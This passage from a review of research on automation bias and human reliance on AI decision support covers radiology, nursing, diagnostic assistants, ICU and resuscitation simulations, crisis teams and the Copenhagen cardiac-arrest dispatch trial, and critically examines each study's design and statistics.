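*g* and *l* also change with the error rate. People learn to ignore a tool that is often wrong, which shrinks both numbers, and they may stop checking one that is seldom wrong, which increases *l*. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a simulation study of how accurate such tools must be, cites reviews in which over-reliance also depended on the complexity of the task, the mental load and the effort of checking. The same software could therefore have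 different break-even rates on a quiet ward and in a crowded emergency department.

Most importantly, the formula gives equal weight to a gain and a loss of the same size. Concern ratings do not measure patient outcomes, and delayed treatment for a patient in danger usually matters more than an unnecessary visit to a stable one. The result depends largely on the chosen weight. If each point of loss counts ten times as much as a point of gain, the break-even rate becomes *g* / (*g* + 10*l*), and the 36% falls to about 5%.

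A tool can also improve average performance while a few patients come to serious harm. Suppose that it scores 1,000 patients and is badly wrong about 20 of them. If nurses perform 53% better when the tool is right and 96% worse when it is badly wrong, their average performance improves by 50%. For those 20 patients, however, the nurses do hardly better than if they had no idea who was in danger. If the errors fell at random, each patient might reasonably accept the risk. But errors tend to cluster in certain groups, whose members would be better off without the tool however good the average is.

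### Whether experience protects clinicians

Dratsch and colleagues also measured how far wrong suggestions pulled the radiologists' ratings towards them. When the suggested category was too high, the average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for the very experienced. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar effect of experience among nine readers who judged 20 brain scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, with and without AI. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among the very experienced it did not change.

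*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern within a single training programme. Ten early-stage and ten advanced radiology residents read 15 written descriptions of breast scans. A language model wrote the cases and two radiologists checked them. Each description included an estimate of cancer risk, and residents were randomly shown either a correct or a wrong version of it. The wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points.

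Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimates were correct and in 45.3% when they were wrong. For cancers alone, their rate fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents' rate hardly changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. They had also noticed that something was wrong, since their median confidence in the estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was correct and 1 when it was wrong. The early-stage residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

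When the AI's estimate was wrong but a resident still chose the right BI-RADS category, the resident's final recommendation matched the AI's error in 19.4% of cases. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees classify findings independently but defer to the AI when deciding what to do about them. If that is right, researchers who record only the diagnosis will miss part of the effect of wrong advice.

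All three studies suggest that experience helps, but their most experienced groups had only five, three and ten people, too few to show how much. Their results also differ on whether experience is enough, since the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still lost 37 points. Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

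These findings are consistent with each other if clinicians resist wrong advice when they can solve the particular case themselves. Advanced residents were right about 90% of the time whatever estimate they saw, so they probably had little need for it. A specialist with a case that is hard for specialists may be about as vulnerable to wrong advice as a trainee with an ordinary case. Years of experience are only a rough measure of the ability to solve a given case, and a poor one when a doctor is covering another specialty at night.

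### A live assistant that makes its own mistakes

When researchers plant errors, they decide how many there are and how plausible they look. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) instead used errors the AI made itself. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it produced suggestions that the doctor never saw.

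The hidden suggestions are the best feature of the design because they help separate doctors misled by the assistant from those who would have made the same mistake independently. In the assisted consultations, the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong 51 times, and the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 29 of those cases (56.9%). In the unassisted consultations, where doctors could not see the suggestion, it was wrong 47 times, and the first diagnosis still agreed with it in 19 cases (40.4%). The difference, about 17 percentage points after adjustment, was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval (−2.7 to 36.8) is compatible with either no effect or a large one.

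Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones (both adjusted). This measure favors the assistant, because a doctor can add its suggestion to the list without dropping their own. For the first diagnosis alone, the adjusted gain was 9.2 percentage points and statistically inconclusive. The doctors had no reference sources in either condition, so those working without the assistant had less help than usual. The study lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its affiliations.

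The published counts give another estimate of the break-even rate, if we assume that doctors who were right when the assistant was right had agreed with it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was right, the doctor's first diagnosis was correct in 73 of 89 assisted consultations (82%) and 47 of 73 unassisted ones (64%). When the suggestion was wrong, the first diagnosis was correct in 6 of 51 assisted consultations (12%) and 14 of 47 unassisted ones (30%). Accuracy with the assistant was therefore about 18 points higher when it was right and about 18 points lower when it was wrong, which gives a break-even error rate of about 49%. The counts are small and unadjusted, but this estimate differs enough from the 36% in the nursing experiment to show that the rate depends on the tool, the task and the people using it. The assistant was wrong in 38% of the consultations, a high rate because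 the researchers chose difficult cases.

Cusacovich and colleagues also divided the cases by difficulty. The assistant raised adjusted accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest. Doctors with the lowest unaided accuracy gained 34.8 points, and those with the highest gained nothing. These patterns are plausible, but the researchers defined difficulty by how often unassisted doctors failed. If a few of those doctors happened to do well on a case, it would be classed as easy, and the assisted doctors would then seem to do worse by comparison. The ranking of doctors by ability has the same problem, and the researchers present both results as hypotheses.

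If the hypotheses hold, weaker doctors would gain the most from correct advice, and the residents' results suggest that they would also lose the most from wrong advice. A hospital that took the tool away from junior staff to protect them would then also deny help to those who need it most.

### The case for following the machine

Experiments that count only how often clinicians follow wrong advice do not measure how often they override good advice, which also harms patients. By that count, a doctor who always accepted the advice of a nearly perfect system would be the most biased doctor in the study, although that doctor's patients would do very well. As AI improves, overriding good advice may become the more common mistake.

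In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians, alongside an announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system starts with a patient's complaint and then chooses questions and tests one at a time, as a doctor would. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system reached the right diagnosis 83.2% of the time and generalist physicians with reference materials 36.1%. On 325 emergency department cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The tests it ordered cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

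These percentages limit how useful an override could have been. Out of 100 difficult cases, the system would get about 83 right and a physician about 36. Even if the physician were right on all 17 cases that the system missed, they would still be wrong on 64 that it got right. Out of 100 emergency cases, the system would miss 20, and the physician would be wrong on at least 53 that it got right. A physician who always trusted their own judgement over the system's would therefore harm at least two or three patients for each one they saved.

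A trial of a previous-generation model suggests that doctors waste good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of such studies, the model alone scored 92%, while physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, so access gave physicians almost none of the model's advantage. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) covers later work in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians, including on real emergency department cases.

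There are good replies to parts of this argument. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or whole teams normally handle such difficult cases, whereas Microsoft compared its system with generalists working alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) cautions that most such comparisons use simulated or written cases and do not establish that the systems are safe in real care. An advantage on famous puzzles also may not carry over to routine work, where the nurses in Ohio found some cases easy that the algorithm got wrong. That last reply is weaker for the emergency cases, because they came from hospital records and Microsoft's system still led on them by more than 30 points.

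The disagreement is about whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad. If they can, a clinician using a tool should do better than either alone, and the right remedy is to help clinicians judge advice better. Otherwise, the clinician's check adds nothing, and the choice is between always following the tool and never using it. The evidence is mixed. Advanced residents lost confidence in wrong risk estimates and kept it in correct ones, and mammogram readers dismissed many false marks. However, the same readers failed to notice cancers the tool had missed, and the nurses could not reliably judge the predictions.

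Cusacovich and colleagues compared doctors using the assistant with the assistant alone and found no significant difference, but their study was too small to rule out a useful contribution from either side. An experiment that could rule this out would record what the clinician decides alone, what the AI advises and what the clinician does after seeing the advice, all on the same cases. It would count both the right answers that clinicians abandoned and the wrong ones they corrected.

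### What these experiments leave out

Errors were unrealistically common in these experiments. They affected 30% of the mammograms after the training set in Dratsch's experiment and half of the altered recommendations in Pakistan, and the commercial mammography product was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases in Nottingham. People who see that many errors in one sitting may become suspicious, so the experiments may underestimate how readily they would follow a tool that is wrong once in 200 cases.

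Cancer was also far too common in the Nottingham set to reflect real screening. Forty of the 60 women had it, whereas screening programmes find it in roughly five or six of every 1,000 women, according to figures that Sánchez gives for a Swedish trial. A radiologist in such a programme sees unmarked scans all day, and almost all of them are normal. The radiologist therefore has good reason to assume that an unmarked scan is normal, but the Nottingham readers missed cancers on unmarked scans.

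Real stakes could have the opposite effect. Dratsch suggested that people rely less on automation when they feel accountable for their decisions, and nobody in these experiments was responsible for a patient. The Turkish residents filled in an unsupervised online form, and the nursing students took part through a course activity. But the participants also had no other patients, interruptions or alarms to deal with, so they had more attention for checking the advice. Nobody knows which influence is stronger. Sánchez concludes that the evidence that relying on AI causes harm comes from single studies or limited designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

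The participants also worked alone, with a fixed set of facts. A doctor on a ward who doubts a recommendation can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and so might discover the error. Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so the second may find a cancer that the first missed. This protects patients less if software has failed to mark the cancer and both radiologists see the same output. Similarly, a nurse at a handover could pass on a judgement influenced by software as her own, and the next nurse would have no reason to question it.

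## Simulations with hospital teams and crisis teams

In a hospital simulation centre, a whole team can treat a mannequin whose pulse, breathing and blood pressure change during the scenario. Staff divide the work, talk and interrupt each other much as they would on a ward. Researchers can measure things they can't measure with written cases, such as what each person knows at each moment, how hard they are working and who tells whom what. The drawback is that each result takes more participants. Four clinicians who each read 20 scans alone produce 80 decisions, but the same four treating one mannequin together produce a single team result.

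### Measuring awareness, workload and talk

The best-known measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for aircraft simulators. Researchers stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and have each participant answer questions alone. The simulation then resumes, and the researchers later compare the answers with the simulator's record. In a simulated cardiac arrest, they might ask for the current heart rhythm (perception), the likely cause of the arrest (comprehension) and what the patient will need in the next two minutes (projection).

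Researchers can measure shared situation awareness by comparing team members' answers. Suppose a team leader and a medication nurse each know the time of the last adrenaline dose at 80% of the pauses. Both will know it at between 60% and 80% of the pauses, depending on how often they are wrong at the same time. Researchers have to check accuracy as well as agreement, because two people who read the same faulty screen will give the same wrong answer.

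SAGAT also tests memory. A nurse who has forgotten a potassium result but knows where to find it gets the same score as one who never knew it existed. Researchers who treat awareness as a property of the whole system would object to this scoring, since the information was within reach. Participants may also learn from the questions at the first pause what to watch for afterward.

The usual measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* describes a large hospital exercise, immediately after which staff rated each of the six from 1 to 20. One rating for a whole exercise cannot show whether workload was dangerously high for half a minute.

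To study communication, researchers film the scenario and code each remark or action, noting who spoke or acted, towards whom and when. A second person codes part of the video to check for consistency. The clinical simulations below rely mostly on these codes and on ratings, response times and decisions, so they give only indirect evidence about situation awareness.

### Intensive care teams with an adaptive ventilator

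Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) coded team communication for *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness*. They randomly assigned 180 intensive care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital to 45 teams of four. Each team treated a mannequin with a heart attack, multiple injuries including a collapsed lung, or septic shock. The AI was a ventilator that continuously adapts breathing support to the patient's data, a task that staff used to do by hand. Participants had worked with it for almost three years on average.

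The researchers coded 9,850 events and tested what happened immediately after somebody consulted the ventilator or a colleague. They gave each link a z-value, where a value above 1.96 means that one event followed the other significantly more often than chance would predict, and a value below −1.96 means significantly less often. In the better-performing half of the teams, doubts (z = 5.09) and new explanations of the patient's condition (z = 3.01) both followed consultations of the ventilator more often than chance would predict. In the other half, neither link was significant (z = 0.87 and 1.55). Both reactions were less likely after questions to a colleague in both halves, though for doubts in the weaker teams the link narrowly missed significance.

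The better teams consulted the ventilator about 16 times in 20 minutes and the weaker teams about 19 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to contradict a colleague when the evidence comes from a machine, because they feel less exposed. They also warn that staff might hide behind the technology and stop voicing their own doubts.

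A significant link in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not prove that the groups differ. If the two z-values are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The difference is 4.22 for voicing doubts, or about three standard deviations, and 1.46 for new explanations, or about one. Only the result for voicing doubts is good evidence that the groups differ, and the calculation treats the events as independent although they come from only 45 teams.

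The negative links with colleagues may also reflect ordinary turn-taking. Someone who asks a colleague a question usually gets an answer, while someone reading a screen gets no reply and is more likely to speak next. The study was observational, so having experienced members could explain both a team's good performance and its readiness to speak up. The study also did not test whether teams would challenge the AI itself, because the ventilator gave no diagnosis and the researchers planted no errors in its data.

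### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, at a bedside with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six simulated patients with sepsis, the doctor prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw doses that appeared to come from an AI system and prescribed again. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and deliberately made two of the six dangerously high or low.

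Doctors said they would stop 83% of the AI's unsafe doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where doctors asked for a senior or second opinion, assuming the colleague would have rejected the dose. Junior doctors asked for help far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), and with these requests included, they caught about as many unsafe recommendations as their seniors. Experiments with written cases usually leave out the option of asking a colleague.

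Doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If only 10 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe, doctors intervening at the same rates would stop 8 unsafe doses and 287 safe ones, so only about one intervention in 36 would catch an unsafe dose. With such a reliable system they would probably intervene less often, but they might then miss more of the unsafe doses. The harm from needless stops is hard to estimate because nobody knows the ideal doses in sepsis. Before they saw any advice, the doctors prescribed widely different amounts for the same patient.

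The 19 doctors with working eye tracking looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not pay more attention to its explanations or go back to the chart and monitor. They may simply have noticed that the dose was far from their own. That would work for extreme doses, the only unsafe ones in the experiment, but much less well for moderately wrong ones.

In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. This made no difference in 36 of 38 cases, but two junior doctors gave in and accepted an unsafe dose they had meant to stop. Two doctors are too few to estimate a rate, but their decisions show that automation bias can reach a doctor through a colleague. The doctors were under no time pressure, which probably made it easier to resist.

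### Alarms, prompts and a chatbot

An older trial, *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (McFarlane, Doig and colleagues, 2018), dealt with alarm fatigue. It cites research in which hospital devices gave 96 to 350 alarms per bed per day, 80% to 99.4% of them false or requiring no action. A nurse with five patients would get an alarm every three minutes at the low end and more than one a minute at the high end. Rather than try to reduce the number of alarms, the researchers gave nurses a wearable aid, based on methods from military systems, that made it easier to find out what each alarm was about.

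Sixteen nurses worked in groups of four in a simulated 20-bed unit, each caring for five patients, with and without the aid. The median response time to important alarms fell from 8.12 to 3.27 minutes with it. The trial was small, and its lead author worked for Philips, which sells patient monitors. But the result suggests that nurses respond slowly partly because it takes effort to find out what an alarm means. If so, AI alerts that show which readings triggered them might get faster responses even if the alerts were no more accurate.

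Cheng, Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork*, tested software that prompts a whole team. Eighteen teams in Calgary and Geneva, each with a leader, a medication nurse and a documenting nurse, spent 12 minutes treating a simulated child in cardiac arrest. Half of the teams had a pocket card with the guidelines. In the other half, the documenting nurse recorded events on a tablet, and the software used these entries to show the next steps on a wall screen and in the leader's and medication nurse's headsets. The software applies published guidelines, so it is closer to automation than to AI as Hou and colleagues define the two.

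Leaders with the system rated their workload 15 points lower on the 100-point version of the NASA-TLX (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 27.0), on which scores from 40 to 60 count as moderate. Documenting nurses rated theirs 13.7 points lower. The estimated reduction for medication nurses was 12.8 points, but with nine of them in each group, it was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the system did not affect medication nurses' workload, but the trial was too small to rule out a reduction.

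Raters who watched the videos, and could see which teams had the system, scored teamwork at 39.2 out of 54 with it and 35.8 without it. Leadership scores did not differ significantly. Four of the nine leaders who used the system were resuscitation instructors, compared with one of the nine who did not, which could account for part of the difference in teamwork.

The designers intended the wall screen to give everyone the same understanding of the situation, but the trial did not measure situation awareness. All the displays relied on the documenting nurse's entries. If the nurse recorded the wrong heart rhythm, the wall screen and both headsets would show the same wrong next step, and the team might carry it out smoothly. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, point out that researchers designed rating scales like the one in this trial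 for teams of people. The scales do not capture how well a team calibrates its trust in an AI system or decides when to override it.

*Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (Monzani, Barra and colleagues, 2026) reports that using a chatbot increased doctors' mental load. Twelve specialists in childhood diabetes each led the treatment of a simulated child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a metabolic emergency, with help from a GPT-4 chatbot that had the latest guidelines. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the chatbot 1.4 for novelty but −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability. They had to give it precise, timed data and sort through long answers while treating the child. It also did not account for cues such as the child's mood or small changes in breathing.

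The researchers had no comparison group and based their finding about mental load on observation and interviews after the scenario. The specialists, all members of the Italian working group on guidelines for this condition, had little to gain from a chatbot that recited guidelines. Later models may also need less help from the user than GPT-4, from 2023. The chatbot only advised, so the simulation did not test the claim in the article's subtitle that AI is not ready to lead such treatment.

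The results may differ because workload depends on who has to supply the system with data. In the cardiac arrest trial, a nurse who already had to keep the record supplied the data, and the leader received short prompts. In the diabetes simulation, the leader had to do the extra work despite already being the busiest person in the room.

### Decisions against the clock

Crisis staff often have little time to check advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They used a task that lay people could learn, choosing medicines for sick aliens according to written rules. Some participants had no help. Others saw an AI recommendation and explanation before deciding, saw it only after giving their own first answer, or had a mixture of these conditions.

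In a first experiment, 159 people worked with and without a timer in alternating blocks. The results were mixed, because people who had worked under time pressure kept behaving much the same way after the timer was removed. In a second experiment, 316 people worked either with or without time pressure throughout. Under pressure, people relied too much on recommendations they saw before deciding, and answered faster with them than in the other conditions. People without time pressure did not show this pattern.

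Participants who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis, those who did not over-rely were more accurate with the AI than the AI alone or people without it. Time pressure therefore seems to add to a tendency that already differs from person to person, so a few staff at a crisis centre could accept nearly everything the AI suggests without this being visible in the centre's average reliance.

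Accepting advice quickly is sensible when the advice is usually right, because it leaves time for other cases. In an experiment in the review by Domfeh and Dancy, participants disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. At those rates, if a system handled 1,000 cases and was wrong in 100, spending an extra 15 seconds on every case would take 250 minutes and lead people to reject 19 more errors, or about 13 minutes per error. A dispatcher with callers waiting could hardly spare that time, but a planner deciding whether to evacuate a hospital easily could.

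The same researchers proposed giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low and less when it is high. Combined with explanations, this policy improved the joint accuracy of people and AI. But it works only if the AI's confidence reflects its accuracy, and SAPEA warns that current models tend to be overconfident, especially when new data differ from their training data. In an unprecedented flood, the policy could therefore rush staff through the cases that most need checking.

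Hou and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to look at a case before seeing its suggestion, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. An ambulance crew that reads an AI's assessment on the way to the scene has not yet seen the patient. Stress can also make people reject correct solutions, so time pressure does not always increase reliance.

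Most of these findings come from people with no experience of emergencies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, criticises the field's dependence on lay users and online workers, and notes that about a third of the studies it reviewed used a simulated AI. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a more realistic setting, a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, where 23 of 92 participants had AI support. However, the participants were chemical engineering students and some staff who knew the process, and few of them handled emergencies for a living.

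### Confirmation bias among crisis analysts

Paulus, Fathi and colleagues (2022) ran a three-stage exploratory experiment on epidemic response with experienced practitioners, described in *On the interplay of data and cognitive bias in crisis information management*. Analysts failed to correct biased data, even when they noticed the bias, because they prioritized quick results. Decision-makers then relied on the analysts' reports and held on to their first conclusions because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports an existing belief and neglect the rest.

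The analysts saw the problem and passed the data on anyway. Although the experiment was not about AI advice, it shows a weakness in relying on human oversight to catch an AI's errors. If crisis staff treat an AI-generated damage map the same way, a warning that the map leaves out rural areas will not be enough. Somebody needs the time and authority to hold the map back until those areas are added.

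SAPEA expects language models to make confirmation bias worse, because they can produce echo chambers that reinforce users' views. A planner who asks for evidence that the eastern district is worst hit will probably get some. The planner could also ask for evidence against this, and the intensive care teams' behaviour suggests that information from a machine can help people to voice doubts. It is unknown which effect is stronger in a crisis centre. In *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making*, Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2022) found limited evidence of how such biases affect judgements in crises, even without AI.

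### Computer models of crisis teams

Some simulations of human-AI teams contain no people. *What to Automate, When, and Why?* (Dert, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent-based model, a program in which software agents follow rules and influence one another. The agents represent a crisis organisation that repeatedly gathers, analyses and shares information and makes decisions. The degree of automation changes the delays, the reliability of information and the level of trust. In a minimal version, performance depended on the automation, how far ahead the forecasts reached and how trust was set up.

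A simulation of a hospital or crisis team can show that a set of assumptions has surprising consequences, for example when one unit's delay spreads to others. But the researchers write the rule for how an incident commander's trust changes after a bad forecast, so they need experiments with commanders to find out whether that rule is right.

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a year of work with a university's emergency team. The team helped develop a simulation in which language models play members of a crowd at a graduation ceremony, so that it could plan an evacuation. The project concerns preparation and gives no evidence of how the team would respond to AI advice during a real evacuation.

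### How thin the crisis evidence is

Domfeh and Dancy set out to include only disaster studies with practical applications or empirical evaluations, and found 51. Many of the results they report concern only the software's performance, not whether crisis teams made better decisions with it. For example, the AIDR platform scored 80% on a measure of how well it separated categories of tweets after an earthquake in Pakistan, and another system reached 73% accuracy on disaster videos. Some of the papers are mainly conceptual, including one on emergency logistics that has no quantitative results.

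The pattern is similar in disaster medicine. Of the 168 studies that Peralta and colleagues reviewed, 76 developed an algorithm or a tool, 17 were simulation studies, only 15 were applied or observational, and only 13 tested a system on external data. The number of publications is growing quickly, with 69 of the studies from 2024 and 2025, but so far there are many more tools than studies of tools in use.

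SAPEA reports a lack of evidence on how much human control is adequate in crisis management, although there is a large amount of work on this question for weapons, automated vehicles and health care. It also reports that crisis organisations do not consistently put a human in the loop or test the arrangement under stress. Crisis authorities in the European Union must provide human oversight for high-risk AI systems, but they lack evidence of which kind works. Some evidence may exist outside the journals, since civil protection agencies do not always publish the results of their exercises. Peralta and colleagues also considered only publications in English.

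### From the ward to the crisis centre

Some of the hospital results probably apply to crisis centres. Typing data into a chatbot will distract a commander just as it distracted the diabetes specialists, and a wall display that depends on one person's entries can mislead an operations room as easily as a resuscitation team. The Swiss teams also resembled crisis teams in that their members had never worked together in the same team before.

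Other results depend on knowledge that crisis staff may lack. The doctors in the sepsis experiment knew roughly what a normal dose was, so an extreme one stood out. A planner who reads that a flood will displace 40,000 people may not know what range is plausible, and would probably miss errors as large as those the doctors caught. The Swiss teams also knew their ventilator well, whereas a crisis team may be using a tool in a real crisis for the first time.

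A twelve-minute simulation around one bed, with everyone in earshot, is weak evidence of how agencies work together over three days when they are in different buildings, change shifts and use different software. SAPEA warns that giving AI more autonomy can reduce situation awareness and disrupt coordination when many people and machines depend on one another. Bienefeld and colleagues expect different patterns of interaction in other kinds of team.

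Simulation is especially useful for studying crises because researchers know the ground truth, which is often missing in real ones. Whoever writes the scenario decides which roads are flooded and how many people are trapped. Researchers can then plant an error in an AI damage map, pause the exercise in several agencies at once and find out who has noticed. Hospitals already hold mass-casualty exercises with questionnaires on workload and teamwork, and organisers could give some of the teams an AI tool. However, researchers cannot use an exercise to determine the right answer to some questions, such as which of two villages should be evacuated first. For these, they can only check whether the planners knew the relevant facts and knew what the AI had left out.

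## Randomised trials in live service

Randomised trials in live service study staff during their ordinary work, with the interruptions, colleagues and responsibility that experiments with written cases leave out. They can also run for years and cover thousands of decisions, which a simulation cannot. But researchers often learn what staff did without learning why.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

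When someone's heart stops outside hospital, a bystander can keep blood moving by pressing on the chest until an ambulance arrives, but often needs a dispatcher to explain how. The dispatcher first has to work out from the caller's words that the heart has stopped. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers do this.

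From September 2018 to December 2019, a model analysed emergency calls to Copenhagen's ambulance service as they happened. Every second it recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. When the probability passed a set threshold, a random number generator determined whether an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen or stayed hidden. Dispatchers were free to ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

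The researchers later checked the calls against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. Among the confirmed arrests that the model had flagged, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without them (P = .15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, and started instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% without. If dispatchers in the alert group had acted on every alert, they would have caught the other 22 arrests and recognised the rest about 20 seconds sooner. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the dispatchers had not complied with the alerts and, in hindsight, had needed more training.

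### Why ignoring an alert can be reasonable

The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110, or about one in 150, were cardiac arrests that ambulance staff had not witnessed. Its sensitivity was 85.0%, so it flagged about 944 arrests. Its specificity was 97.4%, so it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, or about 4,370. Positive predictive value was therefore 944 out of about 5,310, or 18%. The same calculation for the dispatchers, whose sensitivity was 77.5% and specificity 99.6%, gives a very different balance:

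| | Arrests found | Arrests missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | 860 | 250 | 670 | 56% |
| Model | 944 | 166 | 4,370 | 18% |

An alert was even less informative to a dispatcher who had already asked about breathing and consciousness and decided that the patient's heart was beating. The alert group had 2,122 false alerts and only 22 true alerts for arrests that the dispatcher never recognised. An alert that contradicted the dispatcher's final judgement was therefore right only about once in 100 times, or slightly more often if dispatchers agreed with some of the false alerts.

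The number of alerts is unlikely to have caused alert fatigue, because the alert group's 2,581 alerts came to about five a day for the whole dispatch centre, far fewer than staff get on many hospital wards. However, dispatchers could still learn from a small number of alerts that most are false.

The ambulance service might still have done better if dispatchers had acted on every alert. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that doing so would have caught the 54 flagged arrests that dispatchers missed across both groups, but would have required 1,519 more emergency responses, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised. Some managers would accept this for a condition that kills within minutes, but each of those ambulances might be needed elsewhere. A dispatcher could reasonably reject an individual alert even if the service would do better by requiring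 dispatchers to follow every alert.

### Other explanations for the result

The timing supports the view that dispatchers did not act on the alerts. On average, they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared and, when the alert was hidden, 22 seconds after it would have appeared. If they had acted on the alerts at once, the first interval would have been close to zero, so they seem to have carried on with their own questions.

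The recognition rates are weaker evidence. Only flagged calls could enter the trial, and these were also the calls in which people could most easily hear that something was wrong. According to Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the dispatchers and the model missed the same patients, although the model missed fewer. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests, but 90.5% of the flagged ones even without seeing an alert. Alerts could therefore raise recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, even if dispatchers followed every one, yet the researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 10.

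They also analysed 654 calls instead of the planned 712, but this shortfall matters less than the assumed effect. The counts imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −1.6 to 6.8 percentage points. At the upper end, alerts would have caught about 70% of the arrests that dispatchers otherwise missed, and at the lower end they would have done slight harm. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.6 points would need about 1,740 confirmed arrests in each group, which would take seven years at Copenhagen's rate.

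After randomisation, the researchers excluded 4,588 of the 5,242 calls, as planned. Most were false alarms. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how well dispatchers recognise real arrests, but these were the calls in which a dispatcher might have obeyed a wrong alert. The researchers estimated how many extra ambulances dispatchers would send if they obeyed every alert, but not how many they actually sent because of the alerts. The main comparison could therefore show under-reliance but not commission errors.

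The same dispatchers also handled calls both with and without alerts. If they learned from the alerts what to listen for, they would have improved on calls without alerts too, and the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

The servers were too small for the load and left 57,081 of 226,130 calls, about a quarter, unprocessed. The outages affected arrests and other calls equally, so they did not favour either group. They would matter more in routine service, because the model's sensitivity drops from 85% to about 64% when the unprocessed calls are counted, and a dispatcher who sees no alert cannot tell whether the model has detected no arrest or is not running.

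The trial therefore shows that dispatchers did not act promptly on the alerts, but it does not show that alerts fail to improve recognition. Hildt notes that no empirical study has examined why the dispatchers held back, and suggests poor training, lack of trust, unexplained alerts and the many false alerts as possible reasons. Fieldwork, such as researchers have done with dispatchers in Wales, is better suited than another trial to finding the reasons.

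### Choosing who gets the ambulance in Sweden

For several years, the only randomised trial of AI in emergency dispatch was the one in Copenhagen. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) found 39 trials up to July 2021, and the Copenhagen trial was the only one in emergency medicine. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) later reported a more encouraging result from a trial at two Swedish dispatch centres.

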